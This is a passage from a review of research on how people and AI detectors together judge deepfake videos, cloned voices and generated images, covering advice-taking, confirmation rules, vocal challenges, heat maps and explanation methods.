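The crowd and the detector both failed on only two of the 50 videos, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 48. Showing people the detector's predictions could therefore make them more accurate than the detector itself, which would be impossible if it failed on exactly the videos that people get wrong. The two videos were both deepfakes, one extremely blurry and the other filmed from a low angle with glare on the actress's glasses.

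Groh and colleagues labelled each video for features that might explain the differences. On the 14 clips that were grainy, blurry or dark, the detector was right on ten and the recruited crowd on eight. When a clip showed two people, the detector's accuracy on real videos fell by about 22 points, while people did slightly better than usual. Both were better at catching fakes when a face flickered. These results are only suggestive because so few videos had each feature.

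Other comparisons also find that people and detectors make partly different errors. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared people with two detectors on 120 clips from the same contest. The detectors, which had been trained on other collections, did poorly on fakes that people found very easy. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), people and a model agreed only modestly on 40 test videos. The correlation between their answers was 0.33, where 1 means they always matched and 0 means they were unrelated.

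Part of the explanation may be that people have specialised brain mechanisms for seeing faces. To test this, Groh and colleagues turned some videos upside down, misaligned the top and bottom halves of the face in others, and covered the eyes with a black bar in others. Each change is meant to disrupt how people normally take in a face as a whole.

Recruited participants' accuracy, measured as the confidence they placed in the right answer, was 65.5% at baseline. It fell by about four points with inversion, six with misalignment and four with covered eyes. Guessing would score 50%, so each change removed between a quarter and two fifths of their advantage over chance. Visitors' accuracy fell by similar amounts. The detector's accuracy fell by 12 points on inverted videos and did not clearly fall on the others.

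This supports the idea that face perception helps people, but not conclusively. For recruited participants, inversion reduced accuracy only on real videos, so they may simply have found upside-down faces suspicious. And with only 50 videos in each condition, the detector's results are too imprecise to rule out a loss of four to six points, like the one people had.

People's accuracy can also vary with their mood, unlike a detector's. Recruited participants who first wrote about things that made them angry were about five points less accurate on real videos. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it could matter for moderators, who spend their days looking at material that makes people angry.

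### What viewers left unused

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) examines what viewers failed to notice, which an overall accuracy of 73% doesn't show. It considers an ideal decision-maker who knows how viewers' answers relate to the truth, and calculates how much better this decision-maker would do after learning one more fact about each video, such as whether a face flickers. If the fact helps a lot, viewers' answers can't already have contained it.

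In symbols, let $R(D)$ be the best average score that the ideal decision-maker can reach from viewers' answers $D$, and $R(D \cup V)$ the best score from the answers and a feature $V$ together. The value that viewers left unused is

$$\gamma(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

The score for one video is $1 - (\omega - d)^2$, where $\omega$ is 1 if the video is fake and 0 if it is real, and $d$ is the stated probability that it is fake.

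In an invented example, viewers rate every clip in a group as 60% likely to be fake, and 60% of the clips are fake. An ideal decision-maker who knows only this answers 0.6 and scores 0.76 on average. Faces flicker in half of the clips, and 90% of those are fake, compared with 30% of the rest. Answering 0.9 for the flickering clips and 0.3 for the others raises the average score to 0.85. The increase of 0.09 is the value of the information that viewers had not used. Because a feature may matter only in combination with others, the researchers averaged each feature's contribution over every combination of the seven features that Groh and colleagues had labelled.

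Unaided viewers made less use of flickering faces, relative to what they could have gained, than of any other feature. It was the feature the detector used best. Seeing the detector's prediction helped viewers use flicker better, but they still missed much more of its value than the detector did. Viewers were much better at catching fakes with flickering faces, so they don't seem to have overlooked the flicker, but they may have given it too little weight. One possible reason is that some contest videos also had flickering shapes laid over them as distractions, and viewers were told that these weren't necessarily signs of a deepfake.

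Seven yes-or-no features can be combined in 128 ways, but there were only about 50 videos, so an ideal decision-maker learning from them can pick up coincidences. For instance, the presence of a dark-skinned person also came out as informative, although it's hard to see why it would reveal a fake outside this sample. The result for flicker is more believable because flicker is a by-product of face-swapping.

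Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, again using the deepfake data as one of their examples. They advise checking the ideal decision-maker on data it hasn't learned from, which addresses the problem of coincidences. Their measure can also compare assistants by how much each adds to what people already know. A detector that is right 75% of the time but catches the fakes people miss may be a better assistant than one that is right 80% of the time but makes the same mistakes people do.

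In a separate experiment with crowd workers, people improved more when the model's predictions could add more to their own judgement, and when an explanation showed which features of the case made the prediction informative beyond what they already knew. It is an open question whether such an explanation would help with deepfakes, and pointing out the flickering face might be a simpler way to help.

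### Advice or an independent vote

Viewers are poor at deciding when to believe a detector, so one option is to combine their judgments with the detector's by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares showing people a model's advice with a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. Under this rule, a person and the model judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen the model's answer, decides.

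Suppose that people are right about 66% of videos and the detector about 80%, as in the study by Groh and colleagues, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 videos:

- The first person and the detector are both right on 528, and the rule accepts the correct answer.
- Both are wrong on 68, and the rule accepts the mistake.
- They disagree on the remaining 404, and the second person gets 66% of these right, or about 267.

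The total is 795 correct answers, or 79.5%, compared with the 73% that people reached after seeing the prediction. In general, if people are right with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$, the rule's accuracy is

$$pq + p(1-q)p + (1-p)qp = p^2 + 2pq(1-p)$$

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing answers from ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, classifying book reviews and spotting deepfakes. The rule beat advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The deepfake data came from Groh and colleagues and included the four videos of political leaders. Berger and colleagues simulated the rule by pairing people who had answered without advice, so nobody worked under it.

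Asking an independent second person did better overall than showing people the model's advice because of the disagreements in which the model was right. In those cases, people who saw the advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person agreed with the model 71% of the time. Advice worked better when the model was wrong, since people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the model's mistake only 47% of the time. The models were right in 77% of cases overall, so the gains from asking a second person outweighed the losses.

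Berger and colleagues describe advice-taking with two numbers from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let HR be the rate at which people accept correct advice that contradicts them, FAR the rate at which they accept incorrect advice, and $z$ the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

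$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\right]$$

A $d'$ of zero means people can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive $c$ means they are reluctant to take any advice. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6. So people could distinguish good advice from bad slightly, and they strongly tended to keep their own answer.

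It would be easy to take too much from this result, because beating advice is not the same as beating the model. Under the formula, adding two people improves on the model only if

$$q < \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

If people are right 66% of the time, the limit is 79%, so the rule would do only about as well as the deepfake detector. If people are right 54% of the time, about as often as Pavão's participants were with hand-picked Midjourney images, combining an 80% detector with two people would give the right answer only 69% of the time. The simulation supports this. In comparisons where the model also explained its advice, the rule lost in 3 of 16 conditions, all on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones.

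The rule also needs more labour, because a second person had to step in for between a fifth and a half of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison is therefore partly between one person and two. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the best evaluators for this role, which makes sense because the rule did worse than advice when the second person performed poorly.

The rule also would not have protected viewers from the detector's confident mistakes about political leaders. When the detector is wrong, the rule gives the right answer only if both people are right. With unaided accuracies of 56% for the Kim deepfake and 70% for the Putin one, that would happen about 31% and 49% of the time. Participants who saw the detector's wrong predictions did slightly better, at 34% and 55%.

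### Face images, videos and newer fakes

Whether to give more weight to the person or the detector may depend on the medium. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that machines did better than people on still images of faces but worse on videos. The participants didn't see the machines' answers, so the study doesn't test whether seeing them would help.

For the image study, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. Half the faces were photographs from a public collection, and half came from StyleGAN2, an older image generator trained on the same collection. The researchers removed generated faces with visible artifacts such as warping. This made the task harder for people, who depend on visible flaws, but a detector may still have found statistical traces of the generator. The machines' advantage on images may therefore be partly due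 to how the researchers chose the fakes. Videos give people more evidence, including how a face moves.

The videos and detector that Groh and colleagues used are now outdated. Their fakes put a new face on a real recording, and some could be spotted because they flickered. Current generators can produce a whole scene from a text prompt, often with no face in it, and skill at reading faces won't help viewers recognize a fake video of a flood. A detector trained on face swaps could be as confidently wrong about such a video as the contest winner was about Kim's lips.

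How people respond to a prediction may have changed too. The visitors took part between November 2020 and January 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. People's reluctance to change an answer might have weakened since then, which would make over-reliance the bigger problem now. It might equally have grown if people have learned to distrust AI systems. Only a new experiment with current fakes and a current detector can settle this, and it should include a group that gets a second look without a prediction.

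A follow-up study should also include a smaller share of fakes. Half the videos in the original study were fake, and participants knew this. The detector caught 21 of the 25 fakes and wrongly flagged one of the 25 real videos. If it performed equally well on a platform where one video in a hundred is fake, fewer than one in five of the videos it flagged would be fake. Viewers there would have good reason to doubt the detector, even though participants in the experiment had good reason to trust it.

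## Synthetic speech: warning listeners with a detector's verdict

Someone listening to a voice on the telephone can't see the speaker's face and usually can't replay what was said. Banks, insurers and other companies that take calls from customers would therefore like a detector that warns their staff about cloned voices. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested such a warning much as Groh and colleagues had done for deepfake videos. People judged a clip, saw the detector's verdict and could then change their answer. They judged only whether a voice was genuine, as did listeners in most of the studies of unaided listening.

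### Listening without help

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. In each language, all the genuine clips came from one woman reading aloud, and a speech generator trained on her recordings produced the fakes. People who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73.0% of the fakes and 67.8% of the real clips. Others heard real and fake versions of the same sentence side by side and picked out the fake 85.6% of the time, but someone answering a suspicious call won't have the real version to compare. Accuracy was similar in both languages, and people who replayed the clips more often did no better.

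Half of the participants first heard five examples of fake speech. The researchers weighted each answer by confidence, so an answer given with 88% confidence scored 0.88 if right and 0.12 if wrong. Hearing the examples raised the average score by 3.8 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the researchers averaged many listeners' answers to each clip.

Participants mentioned pauses, tone and intonation whether their answers were right or wrong, which suggests that knowing what to listen for isn't enough. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) taught students such cues in a 15-to-20-minute lesson, including odd pauses, audible breaths and the small bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". Students answered "unsure" slightly less often after the lesson, but their accuracy rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.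 A comparison group that read an article about deepfakes instead improved by four points.

The lesson may mainly have made students more willing to call clips fake. When they returned to clips they had first marked "unsure", they correctly identified 85% of the fakes but only about 20% of the real ones. Suspicion caused few errors in this test because 16 of the 20 clips were fake. It would cause far more on an ordinary telephone line, where most voices are real.

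### Doubting real speech

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which players heard one clip at a time and answered "real" or "fake". They compared the results with those from an earlier version of the game, described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021). The earlier fakes came from 13 speech generators and the later ones from 138.

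| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Players' accuracy on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Players' accuracy on fake clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The title refers to accuracy on real clips. Players called 35.9% of genuine recordings fake in 2026, up from 27.3%. These errors do harm even when nobody has cloned a voice, for instance if a family ignores a real call for help or voters dismiss a real recording of a politician.

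Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in fakes as well as before but have become more sceptical of everything. Their figures support only part of this. If players had only grown more suspicious, they would have called more real clips fake but also caught more fakes, and players in 2026 caught slightly fewer. Their $d'$, a measure of how well people can tell two things apart, fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, while their tendency to answer "fake" grew only a little. Much of the drop in accuracy on real speech may therefore have come from real and fake speech becoming harder to distinguish, as one would expect when generators improve.

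Players in 2026 may also have had a good reason to say "fake". The paper describes an even mix of real and fake clips, but if all its figures count the same judgements, an overall accuracy of 68.7% is possible only if about 65% of the clips people judged were fake. The game revealed the right answer after every round, so players could have learned that fakes were more common. The real recordings also came from different collections in the two years. The later analysis included people who had played only five rounds, whereas the earlier one required ten, and this could have lowered the later scores because players improved with practice. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the public trusts recordings less than it did in 2021. The rate at which people reject real clips is better established than the trend, because Mai and colleagues' listeners had also rejected about a third of them.

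The opposite pattern appears when expressing suspicion takes some effort. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. Participants left 96.4% of the speech in authentic recordings unmarked, but they marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic ones. A listener who marked nothing would have scored 100% on the authentic recordings. Half of the recordings, chosen at random, had a label saying they came from a verified source, but the label had no significant effect on how much synthetic speech people found.

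Errors on real recordings also depend on who is listening. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, showed 80 people video clips, including some in which only the voice was fake. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants judged 29.7% of the authentic clips to be fake, compared with 11.2% for hearing participants. Deaf participants without cochlear implants flagged 41.2% of the clips with a fake voice, which was statistically indistinguishable from their rate for real clips. The study didn't test detector warnings, but a warning could give these viewers evidence they can't get by listening, although they couldn't check it by ear.

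### What the detector's score is worth

Players in both versions of the game saw the detector's verdict only after answering, so the game doesn't test whether the verdict would have helped them. The detector's accuracy suggests it would have, though the 2021 score is heavily inflated. Müller and colleagues traced a 95% score to silence, which authentic clips contained and fakes did not, so a detector could succeed just by checking for it. After they trimmed the silence, a detector that was then state of the art did about as well as the players and did poorly on fakes from the same generators. Müller and Choong give 95.5% for 2021 without mentioning the silence problem.

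Their own detector was less accurate on clips from some generators than it was on average. It was right on 83.7% of clips from generators that build speech piece by piece, much as a language model builds text. People also found these clips hard to judge, and they did even worse on clips from commercial services, where they were right 61.3% of the time.

A detector can also do worse than guessing on unfamiliar material. Mai and colleagues trained one set of detectors on the same voices and generator as their test clips, and these separated real from fake perfectly. Detectors trained on other recordings rated a fake as more suspicious than a real clip only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls new generators a fundamental problem for detectors and warns that every detector will label some genuine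 speech as fake.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether listeners and detectors make different mistakes. Müller and colleagues found that people and detectors fail on the same generators, but in another study people recognised genuine speech more often than several detectors did.

### Why ask a caller to whisper?

Mittal and colleagues try to make converted voices easier to detect by asking callers to speak in ways that are hard to fake. In their scenario, an impostor calls a bank using software that converts his voice into a customer's as he talks. The employee asks the caller to perform a vocal challenge, such as whispering a sentence, cupping a hand over the mouth or speaking over music. A real customer needs about six seconds for this. The software has to convert the unusual speech convincingly and immediately,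 though it was trained mostly on ordinary speech. An impostor may know the list of challenges, but he can't record his answer in advance because the employee chooses the sentence during the call.

To find out which challenges work, the researchers recorded 100 people attempting 20 of them. They used FreeVC, a freely available voice converter, to make 1.6 million fakes from the recordings.

The machine that issues the warning measures how badly a clip has come out. It doesn't compare the voice with earlier recordings of the customer, which many companies don't have. Its score is

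$$M = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1 - C) + W + \left(1 - \frac{R}{5}\right)\right]$$

Here $C$ is 1 if a classifier finds that the speaker performed the challenge and 0 otherwise. $W$ is the share of the sentence's information missing from an automatic transcript, and $R$ is a program's estimate of the speech quality from 1 to 5. The machine labels a clip fake if $M$ is above 0.25. If a customer whispers as requested, with $W$ at 0.1 and $R$ at 4, $M$ is 0.1 and the machine accepts the call. If voice-conversion software turns the same whisper into normal speech, $C$ drops to 0, $M$ rises to 0.43, and the machine issues a warning.

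At this threshold, failing the challenge is enough for the machine to label a clip fake, however natural it sounds, because the failure alone adds a third of a point. People who checked the original recordings found that the speakers had performed the challenge only about 86% of the time. A genuine customer who misunderstands the request, or can't whisper because of a speech impairment, could trigger the same warning as an impostor. Mittal and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds for people with known speech impediments.

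The challenges made fakes much easier to detect. With ordinary speech, the machine gave a fake a worse score than a real clip only 56% of the time. That figure averaged 88.7% for the ten best challenges and reached 98% for speaking over instrumental music. Clapping while speaking did not help, at 51%.

It's less clear how long the challenges will keep working. Six of nine challenges from an earlier system, D-CAPTCHA, did poorly against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues nevertheless assert that there will always be some challenge cloning software can't handle, but they did not test commercial voice cloners such as ElevenLabs.

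### Accuracy before and after the verdict

For the experiment with assistance, the researchers chose clips that would be hard to judge. The fakes closely matched the target's voice, and a program had rated the clips highly for quality. Half of the clips were real. Of 100 recruits, 91 passed a screening quiz and became evaluators. They knew that the detector was right 87.7% of the time. For each clip, they answered "real" or "fake", stated their confidence, saw the detector's verdict and could then revise their answer and confidence. They gave 8,372 responses.

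The table shows accuracy for some of the challenges, and the average over ordinary speech and all ten challenges.

| What the speaker did | Before the verdict | After the verdict | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke normally | 52.2% | 66.7% | 14.5 |
| Spoke foreign words | 58.5% | 71.3% | 12.8 |
| Whispered | 69.6% | 78.1% | 8.5 |
| Cupped the mouth | 84.9% | 91.2% | 6.3 |
| Spoke softly | 61.8% | 63.4% | 1.6 |
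| Spoke over a song with lyrics | 90.2% | 90.7% | 0.5 |
| Average | 72.6% | 79.4% | 6.8 |

The average uplift is 6.8 percentage points. Mittal and colleagues also report this gain as 9.3%, which they get by dividing it by the starting accuracy.

The paper also reports 72.6% as the accuracy of an earlier group of 63 people who never saw a verdict, so it is unclear whose answers the baseline represents. After a correct verdict, evaluators changed 781 wrong answers to right ones, and after a wrong verdict they changed 216 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of 565 is 6.7% of all responses, which removes most of the doubt about the baseline because revisions by the same people account for nearly all of the rise in accuracy. As in the video study, some of the rise could still come from people reconsidering their answers regardless of the verdict.

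Even with the machine's help, people remained 8.3 points less accurate than the machine alone. This is uplift without complementarity, although the abstract refers to "complementary advantages". The paper's evidence for these advantages is that people's performance across challenges was only weakly correlated with the machine's (0.12). This shows that people and the machine found different challenges difficult, but not how often they made mistakes on the same clips.

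As with the deepfake videos, people lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They switched 45.4% of the time when they were wrong and the machine was right, which left 939 mistakes uncorrected, and 29.8% of the time when they were right and the machine was wrong. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.4, as in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, but a $c$ of about 0.3 instead of 0.6. The listeners were more willing to take advice, perhaps because they knew the machine's accuracy, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

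Giving evaluators a reason for the verdict made no difference. They corrected 42.4% of their mistakes with a reason and 43.0% without one. The possible reasons were that the speaker hadn't performed the challenge, had said the wrong words or had a distorted voice. None of these identified which moment to replay, so a more specific explanation might still help.

Evaluators became more confident when the detector agreed with them, whether they were right or wrong, and less confident when it disagreed. That's sensible if the detector is usually right, but when it also misses a cloned voice, an employee who believed the caller becomes more confident that the caller is real. A bank that double-checked only the calls its staff felt unsure about would probably miss these calls.

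### Letting the more confident party decide

Mittal and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't depend on persuading the listener. When the listener's verdict differs from the detector's, the rule uses the more confident of the two. The detector's confidence depends on how far the clip's score is from 0.25, so a score of 0.26 is a very uncertain verdict of fake and a score of 0.7 is a confident one.

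On this scale the machine's confidence was often lower than people's, even though it was more accurate, so people's answers would have prevailed in many disagreements where the machine was right. The researchers therefore rescaled its confidence with a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature raises the machine's confidence, so its answer overrides people's more often. Suppose a listener is 75% sure that a caller is genuine, and the machine labels the voice fake with 60% confidence. The listener's answer stands. For the same call, a lower temperature might raise the machine's confidence to 80%, and its answer would then stand.

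At the setting the researchers highlight, people make 56% of the decisions and accuracy is 84.5% (84.3% in a breakdown by challenge). That is 11.9 points better than people alone and 3.2 points worse than the machine alone. The setting is where the accuracy curve crosses the curve for the share of decisions left to people, but the curves cross there only because the graph uses a different scale for each. A company would have to choose its own setting by deciding how much accuracy to give up to keep people involved.

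Mittal and colleagues want people to stay in control because the machine makes mistakes and a company can't recover a call after hanging up. But their rule overrides the listener whenever the machine disagrees with higher confidence. Under the confirmation rule that Berger and colleagues studied, a second person settles disagreements, so at least one person would agree with every decision. If people are right 72.6% of the time, the machine is right 87.7% of the time and their errors are independent, the confirmation rule would be right about 87.6% of the time, almost the same as the machine alone. The company would need a second listener for about a third of calls, which may be hard to arrange while a customer waits.

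When fakes are rare, most warnings would be false alarms, as with the video detector. If one caller in a hundred used a cloned voice, and the detector were wrong equally often on real and cloned voices, it would flag about 14 genuine callers for each cloned voice it caught.

### Speech quality, music and sound effects

None of these experiments tests whether an assistant helps people judge how good synthetic speech sounds, or helps them evaluate generated music or sound effects.

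As with images, researchers usually measure the quality of synthetic speech by averaging people's scores from 1 to 5. There is often no ground truth to compare these scores with. For example, King notes that a speaker can say "I like apples" naturally with the stress on any of the three words.

An automatic quality score could help listeners judge clips. In the *PITCH* data, a program's quality estimates had almost no correlation with people's ratings (−0.05). But the researchers had deliberately picked clips with estimates close to 4.5, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation unlikely. The program might do better on a normal range of clips.

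Asking listeners about a voice's quality may also help them judge whether it is genuine. The listeners who failed to mark most of the synthetic speech in Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment still rated it lower on qualities such as clarity and expressiveness. They seem to have noticed differences that they didn't use when looking for fakes. Asking the same listeners first how mechanical a voice sounds might therefore get better answers, though the experiment used only 20 clips and didn't test this.

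## Images and video: pointing viewers to suspicious regions

In the deepfake and voice-cloning experiments, people saw a verdict or a probability, but nothing showed them where the flaw was. If an assistant pointed to the flaw, evaluators could check for themselves whether it was really there. Two experiments compared this kind of help with a bare verdict, with opposite results. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) found that heat maps did not help. *Deepfake Caricatures* (Fosco, Josephs and colleagues, 2022) found that exaggerating the flaws in a video worked much better than labelling it as fake. Differences in the accuracy of the guidance probably explain much of the disagreement. In both experiments, people judged only whether a face or video was genuine.

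### How a heat map is made

Boyd and colleagues used class activation maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected a detector's verdict. The detector passes an image through many layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, with high values wherever the filter's pattern is present. To reach a verdict, the detector averages each grid over the whole image, multiplies the average by a learned weight and adds up the results. The map uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging:

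$$M(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, f_k(x, y)$$

Here $f_k(x, y)$ is the strength of filter $k$ at position $(x, y)$, and $w_k$ is how strongly that filter counts towards "synthetic". Suppose two filters have weights of 2 and −1. If their strengths are 4 and 1 at an earring, the map's value there is 7. If their strengths are 1 and 3 on the forehead, the value there is −1. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and colours it, so the earring turns red and the forehead blue.

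Red on an earring means that something there raised the detector's score, but a person may not see anything wrong, because the detector may be responding to a faint regularity in the pixels. A viewer might then find nothing and distrust a correct verdict, or convince themselves that an ordinary earring has a flaw.

The maps are also blurry. *Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* (2020) uses a related kind of map, a 28 by 28 grid enlarged to cover a face 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels. The highlighted areas tend to be the eyes, mouth, nose and ears, the most detailed parts of a face. Highlighting the eyes narrows a viewer's search a little, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them.

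### Verdict, heat map or both

For their main experiment, Boyd and colleagues recruited 1,260 people online. Each person judged 18 faces alone and then 18 different faces with one form of help. A third of the faces were photographs, and the rest came from six generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The help came from one of two detectors, one trained conventionally and the other, which the researchers call "human-guided", trained to concentrate on regions that people had found important. Another 300 people later saw verdicts whose accuracy the researchers controlled, in some cases by inventing them.

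| What participants saw with the face | Detector's accuracy | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 56% |
| Heat map | 50% or 60% | 56% |
| Verdict and heat map | 50% or 60% | 56% |
| Verdict, conventional detector | 50% | 59% |
| Verdict, human-guided detector | 60% | 61% |
| Verdict, simulated detector | 90% | 63% |
| Same, with the 90% accuracy stated | 90% | 65% |
| Verdict, simulated detector | 10% | 57% |

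The detector's verdict alone helped people slightly, but adding a heat map removed the benefit. People agreed with the detector more often when they saw both, and Boyd and colleagues suggest that the map made people more confident in verdicts that were often wrong.

This was a poor test of highlighting, because the detectors were too inaccurate to help much. Answering "synthetic" every time would have been right on 67% of the faces, which is better than either real detector and every group in the table. Even the unaided participants had to paint over the regions behind each answer, so they were already searching the face for specific regions. The maps were also hard to read, because each was an animation that moved through the maps of ten models over ten seconds, on top of the face that the participant was trying to examine.

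Wrong verdicts did little harm. Participants agreed with 48% of the verdicts from the simulated detector that was right 10% of the time. If they had ignored it and kept their usual accuracy of 56%, they would have agreed with about 45%. They agreed with 63% of the verdicts from the detector that was right 90% of the time, compared with about 55% if they had ignored it. As the researchers conclude, people seem to have relied more on the better detector without being told which one they had. But the 15-point gap in agreement exaggerates how well they could tell, because about 10 points of it would have appeared even if they had ignored the detectors.

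Because the simulated detectors gave only verdicts, the experiment can't show whether a heat map from an accurate detector would have helped, or whether a wrong map misleads people more than a wrong verdict does.

### Do the maps match what people notice?

The maps may have failed because they pointed to places that meant nothing to people. The human-guided detector was partly a test of this. Its maps were closer to the regions that participants painted (the average squared difference fell from 0.24 to 0.13), but people who saw them were no more accurate. A map that marks where viewers already look may be easy to accept but give them no new information.

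*AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods of making such maps, applied to four detectors. The researchers showed 100 people generated pictures from a set of 52 and asked them to click on one or two points that looked artificial and explain why. They turned the clicks for each picture into a map and measured its cosine similarity to the maps from the detectors. The similarity is 0 if two maps have no overlap and 1 if they have the same pattern.

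The study measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people find meaningful. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the detector did. The survey contained no real pictures, and participants never saw the detectors' maps, so the results can't show whether any of the 16 methods makes people more accurate.

The detectors' heat maps matched participants' clicks best on pictures without people. When a picture contained a person, participants concentrated on the face and hands, while the detectors responded to other areas too. Poletti and colleagues also mapped the clicks separately for each kind of reason participants gave. For nonsense writing, the best combination of method and detector reached a similarity of only 0.22, compared with 0.47 for all complaints about visual quality together. They take the low scores as a sign that detectors combine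 many low-level features and don't isolate concepts such as illegible text. That may be right, but a map built from fewer clicks covers a smaller area, and a broad heat map will match a small area poorly whatever the detector has learned. The poor match would still be a drawback for evaluators, since garbled writing is one of the easiest flaws to confirm once somebody has pointed to it.

### Exaggerating the flaw in the video itself

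Fosco and colleagues changed the video to show viewers what the detector had found, and called the result a caricature. They trained one part of the detector on people's responses to deepfakes, so that it would mark the regions where people perceive artifacts. A second part exaggerates the movement between consecutive frames, but only in the marked regions. A slight wobble around the mouth becomes a large distortion, while the wall behind the speaker stays still.

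They tested it on 50 hard-to-spot deepfakes and 50 real videos, all from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Groh and colleagues also used. Three groups of 30 people watched the videos. The group with no help identified 53% of the deepfakes, the group that saw a text label on the deepfakes identified 78%, and the group that saw the deepfakes as caricatures identified 94%.

In a second test with 400 videos, caricatures raised detection by 14 percentage points when viewers saw a clip for 0.3 seconds, and by 43 points when they saw it for five seconds. They also helped people paying only moderate attention, though not those paying almost none. This matters because Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, found that conditions closer to ordinary browsing, such as brief or low-quality clips, rare fakes and divided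 attention, all lowered detection.

The comparison between the label and the caricature is less informative than it looks. Both appeared on deepfakes and never on real videos, so a viewer who fully trusted either one would have caught every fake. The label's 78% therefore reflects how often people believed a warning that was never wrong. Viewers in the caricature group judged a distorted video instead of the original deepfake. They disregarded the signal much less often, perhaps because they could see the flaw, but perhaps only because a face that lurches around the screen is obviously not a normal recording.

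To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to include real videos that were wrongly flagged and caricatured, as would sometimes happen with a working detector. The reported hit rates cover only correctly flagged deepfakes. If the method exaggerated a real speaker's mouth movements, the result would probably look fake too, and the viewer couldn't catch the mistake by checking the video because the method had altered it. Showing the untouched video next to the caricature would at least let the viewer compare them. Until somebody tests wrong flags, the 94% is evidence only that caricatures are persuasive, which is useful only if the detector is right.

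### Listing the evidence for each flaw

Verus-Insight, a vision-language model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-Insight*, built to detect generated videos, gives its evidence in words, with a time and place for each flaw. Suppose it receives a clip of a woman pouring tea. It works in three steps:

1. It plans the inspection by writing questions that suit the clip, such as whether the cup keeps its shape and whether the tea leaves the spout. The questions are neutral about whether anything is wrong.
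2. It verifies each point against the video. It might report that the cup's handle disappears between the third and fourth seconds, with a box around the cup, and that the tea flows normally.
3. It aggregates the findings into a summary and decides whether the clip is real or generated.

The training examples began with flaws that people had marked in generated videos. The researchers turned each flaw into a neutral question, with the person's description as the answer. If every question had led to a flaw, the model could have learned to report one each time, so they added questions about things that were normal. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of

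$$r = C\,(\lambda + (1 - \lambda)\,Q)$$

$C$ is 1 if the final verdict is right and the answer is in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. For a generated video, $Q$ measures how well the reported flaws match those that people marked. For a real video, $Q$ is 1 only if the model reports no flaws. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the reward the model gets for the verdict alone.

On Verus-Bench, the researchers' own set of test videos, Verus-Insight's verdicts were right 89% of the time, averaged over real and generated videos. But only 17% of the flaws it reported matched one that annotators had marked, and it found only 15% of the marked flaws. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored higher on a measure that combines these two percentages. Verus-Insight did better on an older benchmark, RewardData, where 34% of the flaws it reported matched a marked one and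 it found 37% of the marked flaws. The annotators may have missed some flaws, though they inspected the Verus-Bench videos frame by frame.

When the researchers left the written questions out of the main training stage, the model's verdicts became slightly more accurate on both benchmarks, but it became worse at finding flaws. A developer who chose an assistant by verdict accuracy could therefore end up with the one that gives evaluators less evidence to check.

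These experiments tested the model alone, without people using it to judge videos. An evaluator who checked every flaw it reported on Verus-Bench would find that about five out of six matched nothing the annotators had seen. Showing evaluators only the questions might work better, since a neutral question doesn't push them towards an answer. But the questions covered only about a quarter of the marked flaws, so evaluators would still have to look for the others themselves.

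### Teaching people what to look for

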